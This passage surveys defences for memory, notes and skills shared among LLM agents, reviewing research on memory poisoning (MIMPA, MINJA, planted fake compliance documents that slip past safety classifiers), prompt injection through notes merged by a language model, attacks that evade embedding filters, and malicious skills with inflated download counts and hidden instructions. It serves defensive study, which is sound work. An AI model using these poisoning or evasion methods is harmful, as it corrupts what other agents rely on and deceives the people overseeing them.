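Suppose the banks share this rule: "If the applicant's name differs from the registry entry, do not pass the application." One contributor proposes a version without the word "not". Every agent that follows the new version will pass the applications it should have stopped, but the rule's embedding hardly changes, because the topic and nearly all the words are the same.

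Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight placed it closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Similarities ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. This sentence was harder than most. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the contradiction 77 percent of the time. Negation may be even harder to detect in longer passages. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless words added and 0.98 to its negation.

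Better encoders reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains from further training on synthetic examples, and Cao improved results by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. But many other small edits can also do damage, such as changing "three wrong codes" to "thirty". In code, changing one character can turn a test for equality into a test for inequality. Two programs may also do the same job without having a line in common.

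Honest texts also differ widely from each other. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had committees of ten agents judge claims and explain their reasons. Their filter accepted explanations whose embeddings lay within 0.65 radians of a central one. One in ten honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the honest group's centre. Attacks that kept the popular verdict and corrupted only the reasoning typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, and 90 percent of the most evasive ones fell inside the accepted range. This pilot covered only 40 attacks on 10 tasks, but it shows the same pattern that defeated Krum and the median in 2019, in which the changes attackers need are smaller than the existing differences among honest contributions. In a larger test with 200 attacks, a simple check on wording caught 38 to 80 percent of them at a 5 percent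 false-alarm rate, while a check based on embeddings caught 0 to 8 percent.

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) found much the same in group discussions between agents. Malicious messages that resembled honest ones cut a small Llama model's accuracy on exam questions from 65 to 38.8 percent. One published embedding filter raised it only to 39.3 percent, and another lowered it to 32.6. Giving less weight to messages that the sender's model had generated with low confidence raised accuracy to 52.7 percent. However, a coordinator can measure that confidence only if it sees the model's word probabilities, and a contributor running its own model could misreport them.

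### No midpoint, and sometimes only one witness

Averaging works no better than measuring distance for these updates. If one bank locks an account after three wrong codes and another after five, the average rule, four, is wrong at both. Combining half of one licence-checking skill with half of another may leave out the comparison that both contained. Krum avoids averaging because it returns one of the submitted updates, so a coordinator could run it on embeddings of notes. It would still depend on a meaningful distance between those embeddings and on many honest contributors who say roughly the same thing.

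That crowd may not exist if, for example, only one bank serves customers from a country whose registry drops the second surname. The bank's note about this is true and useful, but no other bank can confirm it, and an outlier test would discard it if its embedding is far from all the others. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues list novelty among the conditions that favour a useful exchange, meaning that an item should differ from what the receiver already knows. A rule that rewards similarity therefore tends to remove the notes from which other banks would learn most. Raising Yang and colleagues' minimum number of supporting cases has a similar drawback, because it removes rare patterns along with flukes.

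The fourth condition, a cap on influence, is easy to state for vectors. If the coordinator shortens every update to length $C$ or less, replacing one contributor's update moves the plain mean by at most $2C/n$. Robust rules can be more sensitive. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that one replacement can move Krum's result by $2C$ and the coordinate-wise median's by at least $2C$ in the worst case. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide any one contributor's effect, so with twenty banks, Krum would need twenty times as much noise as the mean. Text has no comparable cap. A limit on length would not stop a contributor from deleting "not", and one sentence can decide what every reader does in a given situation.

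Having agents score a text partly solves this problem, because the scores are numbers that describe the same thing. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), several evaluator agents score every proposed answer, and the system combines the scores with the geometric median. This withstands bad evaluators as long as most are honest. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives guarantees for panels of 3 to 13 model judges, but leaves correlated errors between judges to future work. That gap is serious when many agents run on the same model. If most judges overlook the missing "not", the median score will not reveal it.

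### Merging text with a language model

Systems that share text usually join the contributions end to end or have a language model merge them. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in FedTextGrad, which adapts federated averaging to prompts. Each contributor tries the shared prompt on its own questions. A language model criticises the answers and rewrites the prompt accordingly, and the contributor keeps the rewrite only if results on those questions do not get worse. The server then joins or summarises the rewritten prompts and sends the result back for another round.

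With three contributors running Llama-3.1-8B, joining their prompts scored higher than summarising them on all three tasks. The difference was small for counting objects (90 against 88 percent) and school mathematics (94 against 92), but large for multi-step arithmetic (69 against 55). But joined prompts grow with the number of contributors, and they soon risked exceeding the 8,192 tokens (word fragments) that GPT-4 accepted at the time. Current models accept much longer inputs, though every agent still has to process the extra text.

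Chen and colleagues blamed the weaker summaries on information packed too densely in some places. They added a sentence to the merging instruction that asked the model to spread information evenly. This helped on object counting and school mathematics. When each contributor worked on a different task, the gain was one or two points, no larger than the reported variation.

Dividing the same data among more contributors also sharply reduced accuracy. In harder tests with GPT-4o, the summarised prompt scored 6 to 13 points lower on three reasoning tasks than a prompt developed on pooled data, but 4 points higher on one mathematics task. These losses all occurred with honest contributors. Chen and colleagues consider Krum and the trimmed mean infeasible for text and suggest that outlier tests on embeddings might replace them. Later results from Xu and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues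 make such tests look unpromising for free text.

Their merging instruction also shows how hard the job is. The instruction is to preserve all the original information, which is sensible if everyone is honest but also means keeping any bad rule that someone has submitted. An instruction to drop anything unusual would instead remove the note about the missing surname.

A language model that merges notes receives its instructions and the notes as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A submitted note can therefore include instructions to the model. If a note tells the model to ignore the other nineteen banks and the model follows that instruction, one bank controls the whole result. An averaging program cannot fail in this way, because nothing inside a vector can change the formula. Merging can also erase the record of which bank contributed what, which makes it harder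 to remove one bank's contribution later.

Some systems don't force all contributions into one text. Yang and colleagues describe FedWorld, which labels each rule as shared, specific to a group, private or unresolved. With such labels, the two banks could keep their different lockout limits. FederatedSkill builds a separate skill library for each contributor, although an agent at the server still does the merging.

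### Typed records

The format of an update can make it easier to check. In a pilot with only eight tasks, Xu and colleagues required agents to explain themselves in a tighter format. The spread among honest explanations shrank about twentyfold, while the attacks stayed about as far from the centre as before. *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) goes further and replaces the explanation with a record whose fields have fixed meanings.

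SYNAPSE shares knowledge about which tool an agent should call. A record has separate fields for a tool's documentation and usage statistics, situations in which it worked, precautions, and templates for calling it, plus an annex for other structured details. A bank might report 400 calls to the registry tool with 380 successes, say that the tool works for limited companies, and warn against using it for sole traders. The coordinator rejects any record that refers to an unknown tool or contains a number outside the declared range.

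The coordinator then merges the records by a fixed procedure. For each tool, it groups similar situations by their embeddings and takes the majority value for each field. It keeps the minority values in a conflict log, which agents later see as advice on when not to use the tool. Fields prevent some of the confusion described above, because a warning filed as a precaution remains a warning even if its embedding resembles that of the opposite advice. But a sentence within a field can still lose its "not", and a false record can satisfy every formal rule.

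Fields also make it clear where privacy noise can go. A contributor limits a number $x$ to the range from 0 to $c$ and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve:

$$\tilde{x} = \min(\max(x,0),c) + \text{Laplace}(c/\varepsilon)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and the total privacy loss after $R$ rounds is $R\varepsilon$. With $c = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has an average size of 100, so a single bank's count carries very little information and only totals over many banks are useful. Chakraborty and colleagues specified this mechanism but switched it off in every experiment. They mask numbers, identifiers and quotations in the text fields, with no formal guarantee.

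The researchers tested SYNAPSE on StableToolBench, where an agent must choose the right tool for a request from a catalogue of 3,180. Five contributors each had 5,000 examples, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made the choices. The model chose correctly 55.5 percent of the time with the merged records, 55.0 percent with all the experience pooled centrally, and 39.4 percent with one contributor's experience alone. It scored 52.8 percent with only the official tool descriptions, so shared experience added less than three percentage points. The gain rose to about ten points when the researchers guaranteed that the right tool was on the model's shortlist.

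Another experiment added contradictory advice and varied how the coordinator merged the records and how they were presented to the model. The table lists the share of correct choices over 258 requests.

| Merge | Shown to the model as | No added contradictions | Contradictions at a 60% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field by field | Labelled fields | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Field by field | One string | 46.0% | 41.6% |
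| Whole string | Labelled fields | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Whole string | One string | 49.7% | 50.1% |

Typed records helped only when their fields reached the reader intact. Most of the advantage appeared before anyone added a contradiction, so it came more from clearer presentation than from resistance to bad updates. Keeping the dissent, delaying it by a round or discarding it made no measurable difference. The requests in this benchmark closely follow the tool descriptions, so contradictory advice cannot change which tool is right. The contradictions were also injected at random, whereas an attacker would choose the tools and situations that mattered. Typed records are easier to check, but these results do not show that they resist poisoning.

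In a further test, an agent running GPT-4o had 14 well-documented shop tools. Every version of the record format raised the accuracy of its tool calls by at least 6.7 points, but shared experience gave no measurable benefit beyond that of the documentation.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that StableToolBench's pool of training examples contained all 729 test requests word for word. A classifier that looks only at which words occur scored 100 percent on the original data. After the researchers removed exact and near duplicates, it still scored 81.7 percent, 26 points above the best language-model result. The pool also contains labelled requests for every tool, including those the benchmark describes as unseen. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether shared knowledge helps an agent choose a tool for which nobody has labelled examples, which is the main reason to share such knowledge.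 An earlier test on mathematics topics had a similar flaw, with the word-based classifier scoring 92 percent and the language model 44 percent.

### When honest specialists are meant to differ

Outlier tests can fail even when updates are numerical. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Agents that run the same model can pass these caches to each other instead of writing messages. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several specialist agents different pieces of evidence and had a coordinator answer questions from the specialists' caches.

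On 65 questions with the small model Qwen3-4B, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8 percent of the time with caches and 23.1 percent with short text messages. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. The caches took about 279 megabytes per question. Of 21 correct answers from caches, 10 became wrong when the researchers removed one particular specialist. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not.

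The experiments did not include Krum or the median, but they did include several ways to exclude a bad specialist. The simplest rejected any cache whose numbers were more than 1.25 times as large as the typical value among its peers. This caught two crude kinds of corruption in all 65 cases without rejecting an honest specialist, and accuracy recovered from zero to between 34 and 39 percent. It caught none of the attacks that kept the numbers at a normal size. The strongest of these required full access to the coordinator's model and reduced accuracy from 32.3 to 7.7 percent. A learned filter also caught none when the attacker took it into account, and did slightly worse than dropping specialists at random. Removing two specialists to allow for two bad ones would discard about half the evidence.

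Having a reviewer read the specialists' short text messages did not help either. When one specialist argued for a false answer, the reviewer caught 33 of 65 culprits but also rejected 89 of 188 honest specialists, and accuracy fell from 23.1 to 20.0 percent.

A cryptographic tag binds a cache to its sender, the session and the accompanying message, so the coordinator can detect changes made in transit. In a replay of earlier runs, the check accepted all 774 honest records and rejected all 295 altered ones. It does not protect against a specialist that produces a harmful cache and signs it correctly.

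### What remains for each kind of update

Voting does not require distances or averages between updates. Agents can vote on the value of a field or give a yes-or-no verdict on a whole entry. The rule for choosing a winner matters, however. In one of the runs by Xu and colleagues, eight honest agents split five to three. Two attackers joined the minority to make a tie, and the minority's answer won under the published tie-break rule. If there are at most $f$ attackers, an answer that leads by more than $f$ votes must also lead among honest agents, because attackers can have supplied at most $f$ of its votes. Requiring this lead reduced the share of tasks with a decision from 90 to 72 percent when two of the ten agents were attackers.

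Testing by execution means running an update, or an agent that uses it, on tasks with known outcomes. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Yang and colleagues observe that this is enough to calculate a tool's success rate, which requires only the total numbers of calls and successes. They also note that generating new text under differential privacy could provide a formal guarantee for notes, whereas randomly changing existing wording can make it incoherent.

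| Update | Robust averaging | Distance-based outlier tests | Voting | Testing by execution | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter vectors | Works: limits the error if enough contributors are honest | Works in part: misses attacks within honest variation | Works in part: verdicts only, as exact values rarely match | Works in part: misses backdoors | Works: vectors add up, though outliers stay hidden | Works: clipping limits the noise needed |
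| Counts and scores | Works: medians for scores, caps for counts | Works in part: honest banks differ in size | Works in part: suits short rating scales | Works in part: can retry tools but not recount private cases | Works: totals are enough | Works: a declared range sets the noise |
| Typed records | Works in part: numeric fields only | Works in part: a fixed format narrows honest variation | Works: fields can match exactly, though rare cases lose | Works in part: rules need a realistic test setting | Works in part: numeric totals only | Works in part: numeric fields only |
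| Free text | Fails: two notes have no midpoint | Fails: honest notes differ as much as attacks | Works in part: judges can share a blind spot | Works in part: shows effects only on the tasks tried | Fails: notes have no sum | Works in part: requires private text generation |
| Executable skills and code | Fails: a blend of two programs may not run | Fails: one character can reverse a check | Works in part: reviewers can miss the same fault | Works in part: catches only what the tests trigger | Fails: programs have no sum | Fails: random changes break programs |

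## How poisoned text and skills get into shared memory

A coordinator cannot average notes or reliably spot outliers among them, so agents and their owners rely on other signs that a text deserves trust. They may trust a record because it came from a task the team solved or from everyday use of the system, a document because it looks like company policy, or a skill because it has thousands of downloads. Attackers can produce all of these signs for harmful text. Most of the evidence of such attacks on shared memories comes from researchers' experiments, but real attackers are already active in public skill registries.

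### Records of solved tasks

Some systems store records of tasks that agents solved and show them to agents facing similar tasks. These records can contain false statements even when the final answer is correct. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, built an attack called MIMPA that exploits this. A malicious agent helps its team solve one task and adds a false statement about a different task that it expects later. Because the team's answer is right, the system stores the whole record, including the false statement. For example, a bank's agent could correctly resolve a transliteration problem and add a false remark that a certain type of company needs no ownership check.

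In the experiments, three agents, one of them malicious, debated multiple-choice questions for two rounds and then voted. Each team answered ten questions before the one the attacker wanted to corrupt. The attacker had no direct access to the memory, but it could plant its statement in up to three of those ten. The basic memory kept every record with a correct answer and showed the agents the three records most similar to the new question. A managed alternative, G-Memory, supplied one full record and a few general lessons drawn from past tasks.

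The table shows the share of questions on which the team switched from the right answer to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning in many subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams.

| Memory and attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: planted record, and attacker cites it in the debate | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
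| Basic: planted record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic: attacker makes the claim directly, nothing planted | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Managed: planted record, and attacker cites it in the debate | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| Managed: planted record, attacker absent | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| Managed: attacker makes the claim directly, nothing planted | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |

With basic memory, the false claim succeeded four to nine times as often when the attacker could point to a stored record. In one case an honest agent calculated the correct price, $4,210.78, but chose the attacker's figure of $4,738.42 because the record supported it. The system's prompt probably contributed, since it described each record to agents as coming from a verified success. With managed memory the advantage was smaller. On TruthfulQA, a direct claim from the attacker even worked better than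 a planted record with no attacker present.

Ahn and Chang split the success rate of the full attack into three stages:

$$\text{attack success} = \text{storage} \times \text{retrieval} \times \text{influence}$$

Storage is the share of cases in which at least one poisoned record enters the memory. Retrieval is the share of those cases in which the system later shows a poisoned record to the agents. Influence is the share of cases with retrieval in which the team then gives the attacker's answer. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of all cases in which the attack passes every stage. For MMLU-Pro with basic memory, that is 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380, or 32.5 percent.

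Storage succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time in every setting. Managed memory helped mainly by reducing retrieval from 87–100 percent to 51–58 percent. Influence was lowest on MMLU-Pro, where agents can often work out the answer themselves, but that protection depends on the model. Gemma4-31B, which ran with extended reasoning switched off, almost always rejected direct claims. With basic memory, however, the full attack succeeded against it on 88 to 93 percent of questions, including those from MMLU-Pro. A model that rejects direct claims from another agent may therefore still accept claims stored in its team's shared memory.

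The researchers also had a separate model audit the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. If only attacks with no flagged transcripts count as successes, the success rate with basic memory falls to 15.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, 45.8 percent on TruthfulQA and 67.2 percent on MedMCQA. With managed memory, the figures are 7.4, 17.7 and 27.6 percent. On the medical questions with basic memory, the auditor flagged the planting stage in only 3 percent of cases. A false exception in a specialist field looks much like a true one, such as the note about a registry that drops the second surname.

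These rates probably overstate the danger to a large store. The attacker knew the target question in advance, and each memory started empty, so a poisoned record competed with at most nine others. Among thousands of records, it would be less likely to reach the agents.

### Skills distilled from real successes

Agents can also condense their successes into skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, 103 of them from 2026. Crude attempts to poison this process tend to fail. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests two earlier attacks on two systems that turn experience into skills. The systems rejected the harmful behaviour as unsafe in 24 of 36 attempts, and only 3 attempts produced the complete harmful skill.

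Their own attack uses only genuine successes. The attacker chooses which experiences the system learns from and attaches explanations that credit one particular behaviour for each success, but cannot change what happened or whether the task succeeded. The behaviour is right in every chosen case, but the resulting skill applies it too widely. For example, a bank might submit fifteen cases in which an agent rightly treated two spellings as the same name, all involving transliteration. The skill might then advise agents to overlook any difference in names, even though checking each case individually would reveal nothing false.

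Attack success varied widely between the two systems and the three tasks:

| System | Judging whether one sentence implies another | Recognising paraphrases | Writing data-analysis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | 73.7% | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 95.71 percent is the highest of these six results. In that setting, accuracy fell from 78.6 to 3.8 percent. The attack also requires considerable control over the evidence. With five chosen experiences instead of fifteen, it succeeded 23.5 percent of the time in the same setting. A library that draws on many contributors' successes would presumably dilute one attacker's selection.

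When Zhang and colleagues removed the attached explanations, AutoSkill's accuracy rose from 24 to 96 percent on sentence implication, but only from 44 to 45 percent on the coding task. This suggests that a coordinator should be wary of contributors' own accounts of why they succeeded, and perhaps discard them, though that would not be enough for every task.

### Questions from ordinary users

An attacker outside the team can poison shared memory just by asking an agent questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, MINJA, which works against agents that keep one memory for all users and reuse past questions and answers as examples. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write flawed reasoning, which then enters the memory as the agent's own work. In the systems the researchers modelled, the user's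 feedback helps decide which answers to keep, so attackers can approve their own poisoned answers. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the flawed example and follows it, so a question about one patient might return another patient's prescription.

Across agents for shopping, hospital records and exam questions, the malicious records entered memory in 98.2 percent of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8 percent. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

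Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these conditions were idealised, because a system in real use already holds many legitimate records. When the memory started empty, their version of the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent with a small Llama model. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.7 percent and zero, respectively.

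Legitimate records protected GPT-4o-mini by usually displacing the malicious ones at retrieval. The Llama model still received the malicious instructions almost every time but followed the correct examples. The test was small, with one pair of patients and one target question, although it used 50 wordings of the attack. It suggests that poisoning works best when a store holds few other records on the subject. A bank consortium's notes on common documents would then be fairly safe, but if its only note on an unusual registry were poisoned, there would be no correct notes to counteract it.

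### Uploaded documents that return as policy

An outsider's text can also look official if the store doesn't record where it came from. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose agents write reports from a shared collection of documents. The attacker uploads one text that reads like a compliance policy and leads agents to include in their reports an identifier, such as a customer number, that the real rules forbid. The store doesn't label texts by origin, so agents retrieve this one alongside genuine policies. After each session, the system saves the agents' reports to the store, where the false rule can reappear as the agents' own work.

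The researchers tested 70 such documents, placing each in a store with 90 genuine ones and running three agents in sequence. With the main model, 65 of them changed the reports and got past two of the four safety classifiers completely. In 59 of those cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority while reasoning. The classifiers checked only the documents and the finished report, not that reasoning.

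In the paper's detailed results, two general-purpose classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, flagged 20 and 30 percent of the finished reports, although the abstract says that all four classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. WildGuard also flagged 14 percent of the documents on upload. AprielGuard, the only classifier trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian flagged nothing in the main test. The documents' official tone seems to explain much of the evasion, since WildGuard caught four of five documents that the researchers rewrote as blunt orders. All four classifiers caught all five entries in the style of MINJA.

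With the 14 strongest documents, the measured safety of the reports fell to 19 percent of its starting level within five sessions and was no better after twenty. However, the size of the harm depends heavily on how it is measured. A search for the forbidden field's name found it in about 19 percent of cases, whereas a language model acting as judge reported a violation in 88 percent. Ahad and colleagues attribute the difference to outputs that convey the identifier without naming the field, so the higher figure depends on the judge's accuracy.

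The paper uses the term Misattribution Gap for cases where investigators blame the model for a fault in the memory. The researchers tested three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure on 64 failures caused by a planted document. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time. Only the first method supports the paper's claim that investigators would blame the model in all 64 cases, and none of the three was reliable. An owner who trusts a result that wrongly attributes the failure to the model will retrain the model and leave the document in place.

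Ahad and colleagues also prove that an auditor who sees only the agents' behaviour cannot tell whether poisoned memory caused it, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same session logs. The proof does not cover an auditor who can inspect the memory and trace its entries.

Commercial agents have had related weaknesses. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a way to compromise the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. A single poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Cisco's researchers demonstrated and disclosed the attack, and a fix followed.

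Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that, over 60 days, identified 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memory of AI assistants. But an assistant's memory often serves one person, and there is still little public evidence of attackers poisoning a memory that several owners share.

### How many public skills are harmful

Public registries accept skills from a very wide range of contributors. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that in January 2026 no AI agent vendor maintained an official central registry of all skills, but two community registries had indexed 98,380 skills from public code repositories.

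Several teams have since measured how many such skills are malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own computers (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and two researchers checked each skill that its detector flagged. The security company ESET ran a larger scan, which Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) summarises.

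| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, to February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Seven registries, March 2026 | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| ESET, May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |

The ClawHub figure is a minimum, because the researchers had no time to check every flagged skill by hand. It also counts copies separately, and one party had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. In ESET's scans, the number of malicious skills grew fivefold between March and May, but the number of skills examined grew fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from about 1 percent to a third of a percent. All these figures describe the skills available and do not show how often agents load the malicious ones.

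Many more skills are vulnerable without being malicious. On ClawHub, 13.4 percent had at least one issue that Snyk's scanner rated critical, and 17.7 percent read web pages or other outside content. Anyone who can edit that content can try to instruct the agent, even if the skill itself is not malicious. Another 2.9 percent depended on code or instructions from an outside address, so their behaviour could change after a reviewer approved them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring a skill's intent separately from the power it gives an agent. It cites an earlier finding that most of 473 popular skills would carry out a malicious action under some configuration.

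### Popularity that anyone can manufacture

Users faced with hundreds of thousands of skills tend to choose popular ones. This makes some sense, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues among the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh. But *SkillProbe* (2026) found that a skill's download count had little to do with its security, and researchers have shown that an outsider can easily change the count.

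The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the downloads of a deliberately backdoored skill to more than 4,000, as he explains in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*. The registry, an early version of ClawHub, did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a later flaw in ClawHub that let anyone raise any skill's download count without limit. Silverfort used the flaw to promote a test skill that posed as an email tool and sent out a small amount of data. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*, the skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days.

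The security firm AIR used a harmless fake skill to test scanners as well as users. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own account, reached 26,000 agents. These were all demonstrations, but real users ran the skills.

### Campaigns by real attackers

Criminals began using ClawHub on a large scale in early 2026. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account published more than 300 malicious skills disguised as useful tools. The skills often looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download malware from elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports almost 7,000 downloads of this account's skills, which ranked among the registry's most downloaded.

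ClawHub responded by scanning every skill, which reduced the problem but did not end it. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked, including two that stole information from Mac users. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported on an analysis of 35,878 skills, some of which hid instructions from human or automated reviewers. By November, the security company Acronis had identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

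*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found mostly familiar software attacks, whose usual aims included stealing passwords and data. The difference is that a skill runs while the agent is working on a user's task, so reading a password file can look like part of setting up a login. One skill arranged for every later session of the agent to fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again.

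Malicious skills often rely on instructions to the agent. In Snyk's sample, all the confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, and 91 percent also contained text meant to manipulate the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a later analysis by Ox Security, in which 44 percent of suspicious skills contained instructions for agents to send data out and none ran code on installation.

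These campaigns differ from MIMPA and the false policy documents, which quietly corrupt the information agents rely on. Attackers may have little use for such methods while theft is easy. They may also be using them unnoticed, since the effects of a poisoned memory can look like model errors.

Some attackers build trust before they abuse it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign found by the company Zenity Labs. The attackers copied existing skills, waited while people installed them, and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, but download counts are easily inflated, so this figure does not establish the number of victims. Checking a skill only when it first appears would miss malicious code added in later versions.

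A campaign called TrojanPony, active since July 2026, also relied on copies of popular skills. The copies kept their original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises AIR's findings in *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*. By late November AIR had traced 487 affected projects, 413 of which were surviving copies of the malicious skills. Five of the malicious repositories together had 2,482 stars (public endorsements by users), a number AIR suspects the attackers inflated. One of the skills was still on skills.sh on November 26 and had passed three separate security scans.

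## Checks made before an update is accepted

An admission check is a test that an update must pass before other agents can read it. A coordinator can learn little about an update from its downloads, stars or official tone, so it has to examine the update itself. The checks that need the fewest resources cover only the sender and the form of the record, so it makes sense to run them first. Those that need the most resources involve running the update on real tasks.

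### Who wrote it and where it may go

A coordinator first needs to know who sent an update and whether that contributor may write to this part of the store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe MemClaw, a commercial memory service that teams of agents share. They define a write as

$$w_i = (a_i,\ c_i,\ s_i,\ t_i,\ p_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the writing agent, $c_i$ the content, $s_i$ the scope (who may read it), $t_i$ its place in time and $p_i$ its provenance. MemClaw works out an agent's identity from its access key and discards any name the agent supplies, so an agent cannot pose as a colleague. Permissions rise in four levels. An agent at level 0 can only read. Level 1 adds writing to its own team's memory, level 2 reading other teams' memories, and level 3 writing to them.

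To test provenance, the researchers wrote 50 chains of four notes about fictional technical incidents. Each note after the first named the one it derived from. The service later reconstructed all 50 chains with the right writer at every step, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. But the test program declared every source correctly, so the result shows that the service preserves the links it receives, while a writer can still leave one out.

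Permissions were enforced less reliably. A level 1 agent could read another team's entry by requesting it by identifier, because the program checked only that both teams belonged to the same customer. The company fixed this within a day, and all 36 later attempts at such reads failed. Searches limited to one team also returned secrets outside the searching agent's scope in 72 of 164 attempts, although these searches ran under a key for the whole customer account. A scope label protects an entry only if every route into the store enforces it. Because the researchers were testing their own group's product, the unfavourable results are more believable than the favourable ones.

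A contributor can also sign an update with a private cryptographic key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the text is true or still current, that the signer saw the evidence first-hand, or that different keys belong to different owners. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, point out that an outdated record may have an authentic receipt while a current one has none. If a bank shortens its lockout from 30 minutes to ten, the signature on the note giving the old duration remains valid. Signatures are still useful because they let a coordinator find everything a contributor signed if that contributor turns out to be unreliable.

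### Tentative records and commit checks

Databases have long kept a change hidden from other users until it is complete and has passed its checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply this idea to agent memory. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. It gives a value for one attribute of one thing, such as the order of names in a particular registry. It also carries the writer's confidence, the authority of the source, a period of validity, permissions, and links to the records it came from. When the agent asks to commit the record, MemTX runs four checks:

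1. Evidence: the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of 0.9 or more, as users and highly trusted tools do.
2. Validity: the current time must fall within the record's period of validity.
3. Conflict: MemTX looks for a different value for the same attribute. Two values can coexist if their periods don't overlap. If another agent committed a rival value after the writer took its snapshot of the store, the new record is out of date and fails, whatever its authority. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This step also blocks records that copy private material to a wider audience.
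4. Dependencies: the record fails if the system is about to withdraw anything it derives from.

MemTX quarantines any record that fails, with a stated reason, and may check it again later. After admitting a record, MemTX still blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and emails, while any tentative record outside the agent's snapshot is pending. If someone withdraws a committed record, MemTX follows its links forward, revoking beliefs derived from it, quarantining summaries that used it, and logging any action it cannot undo.

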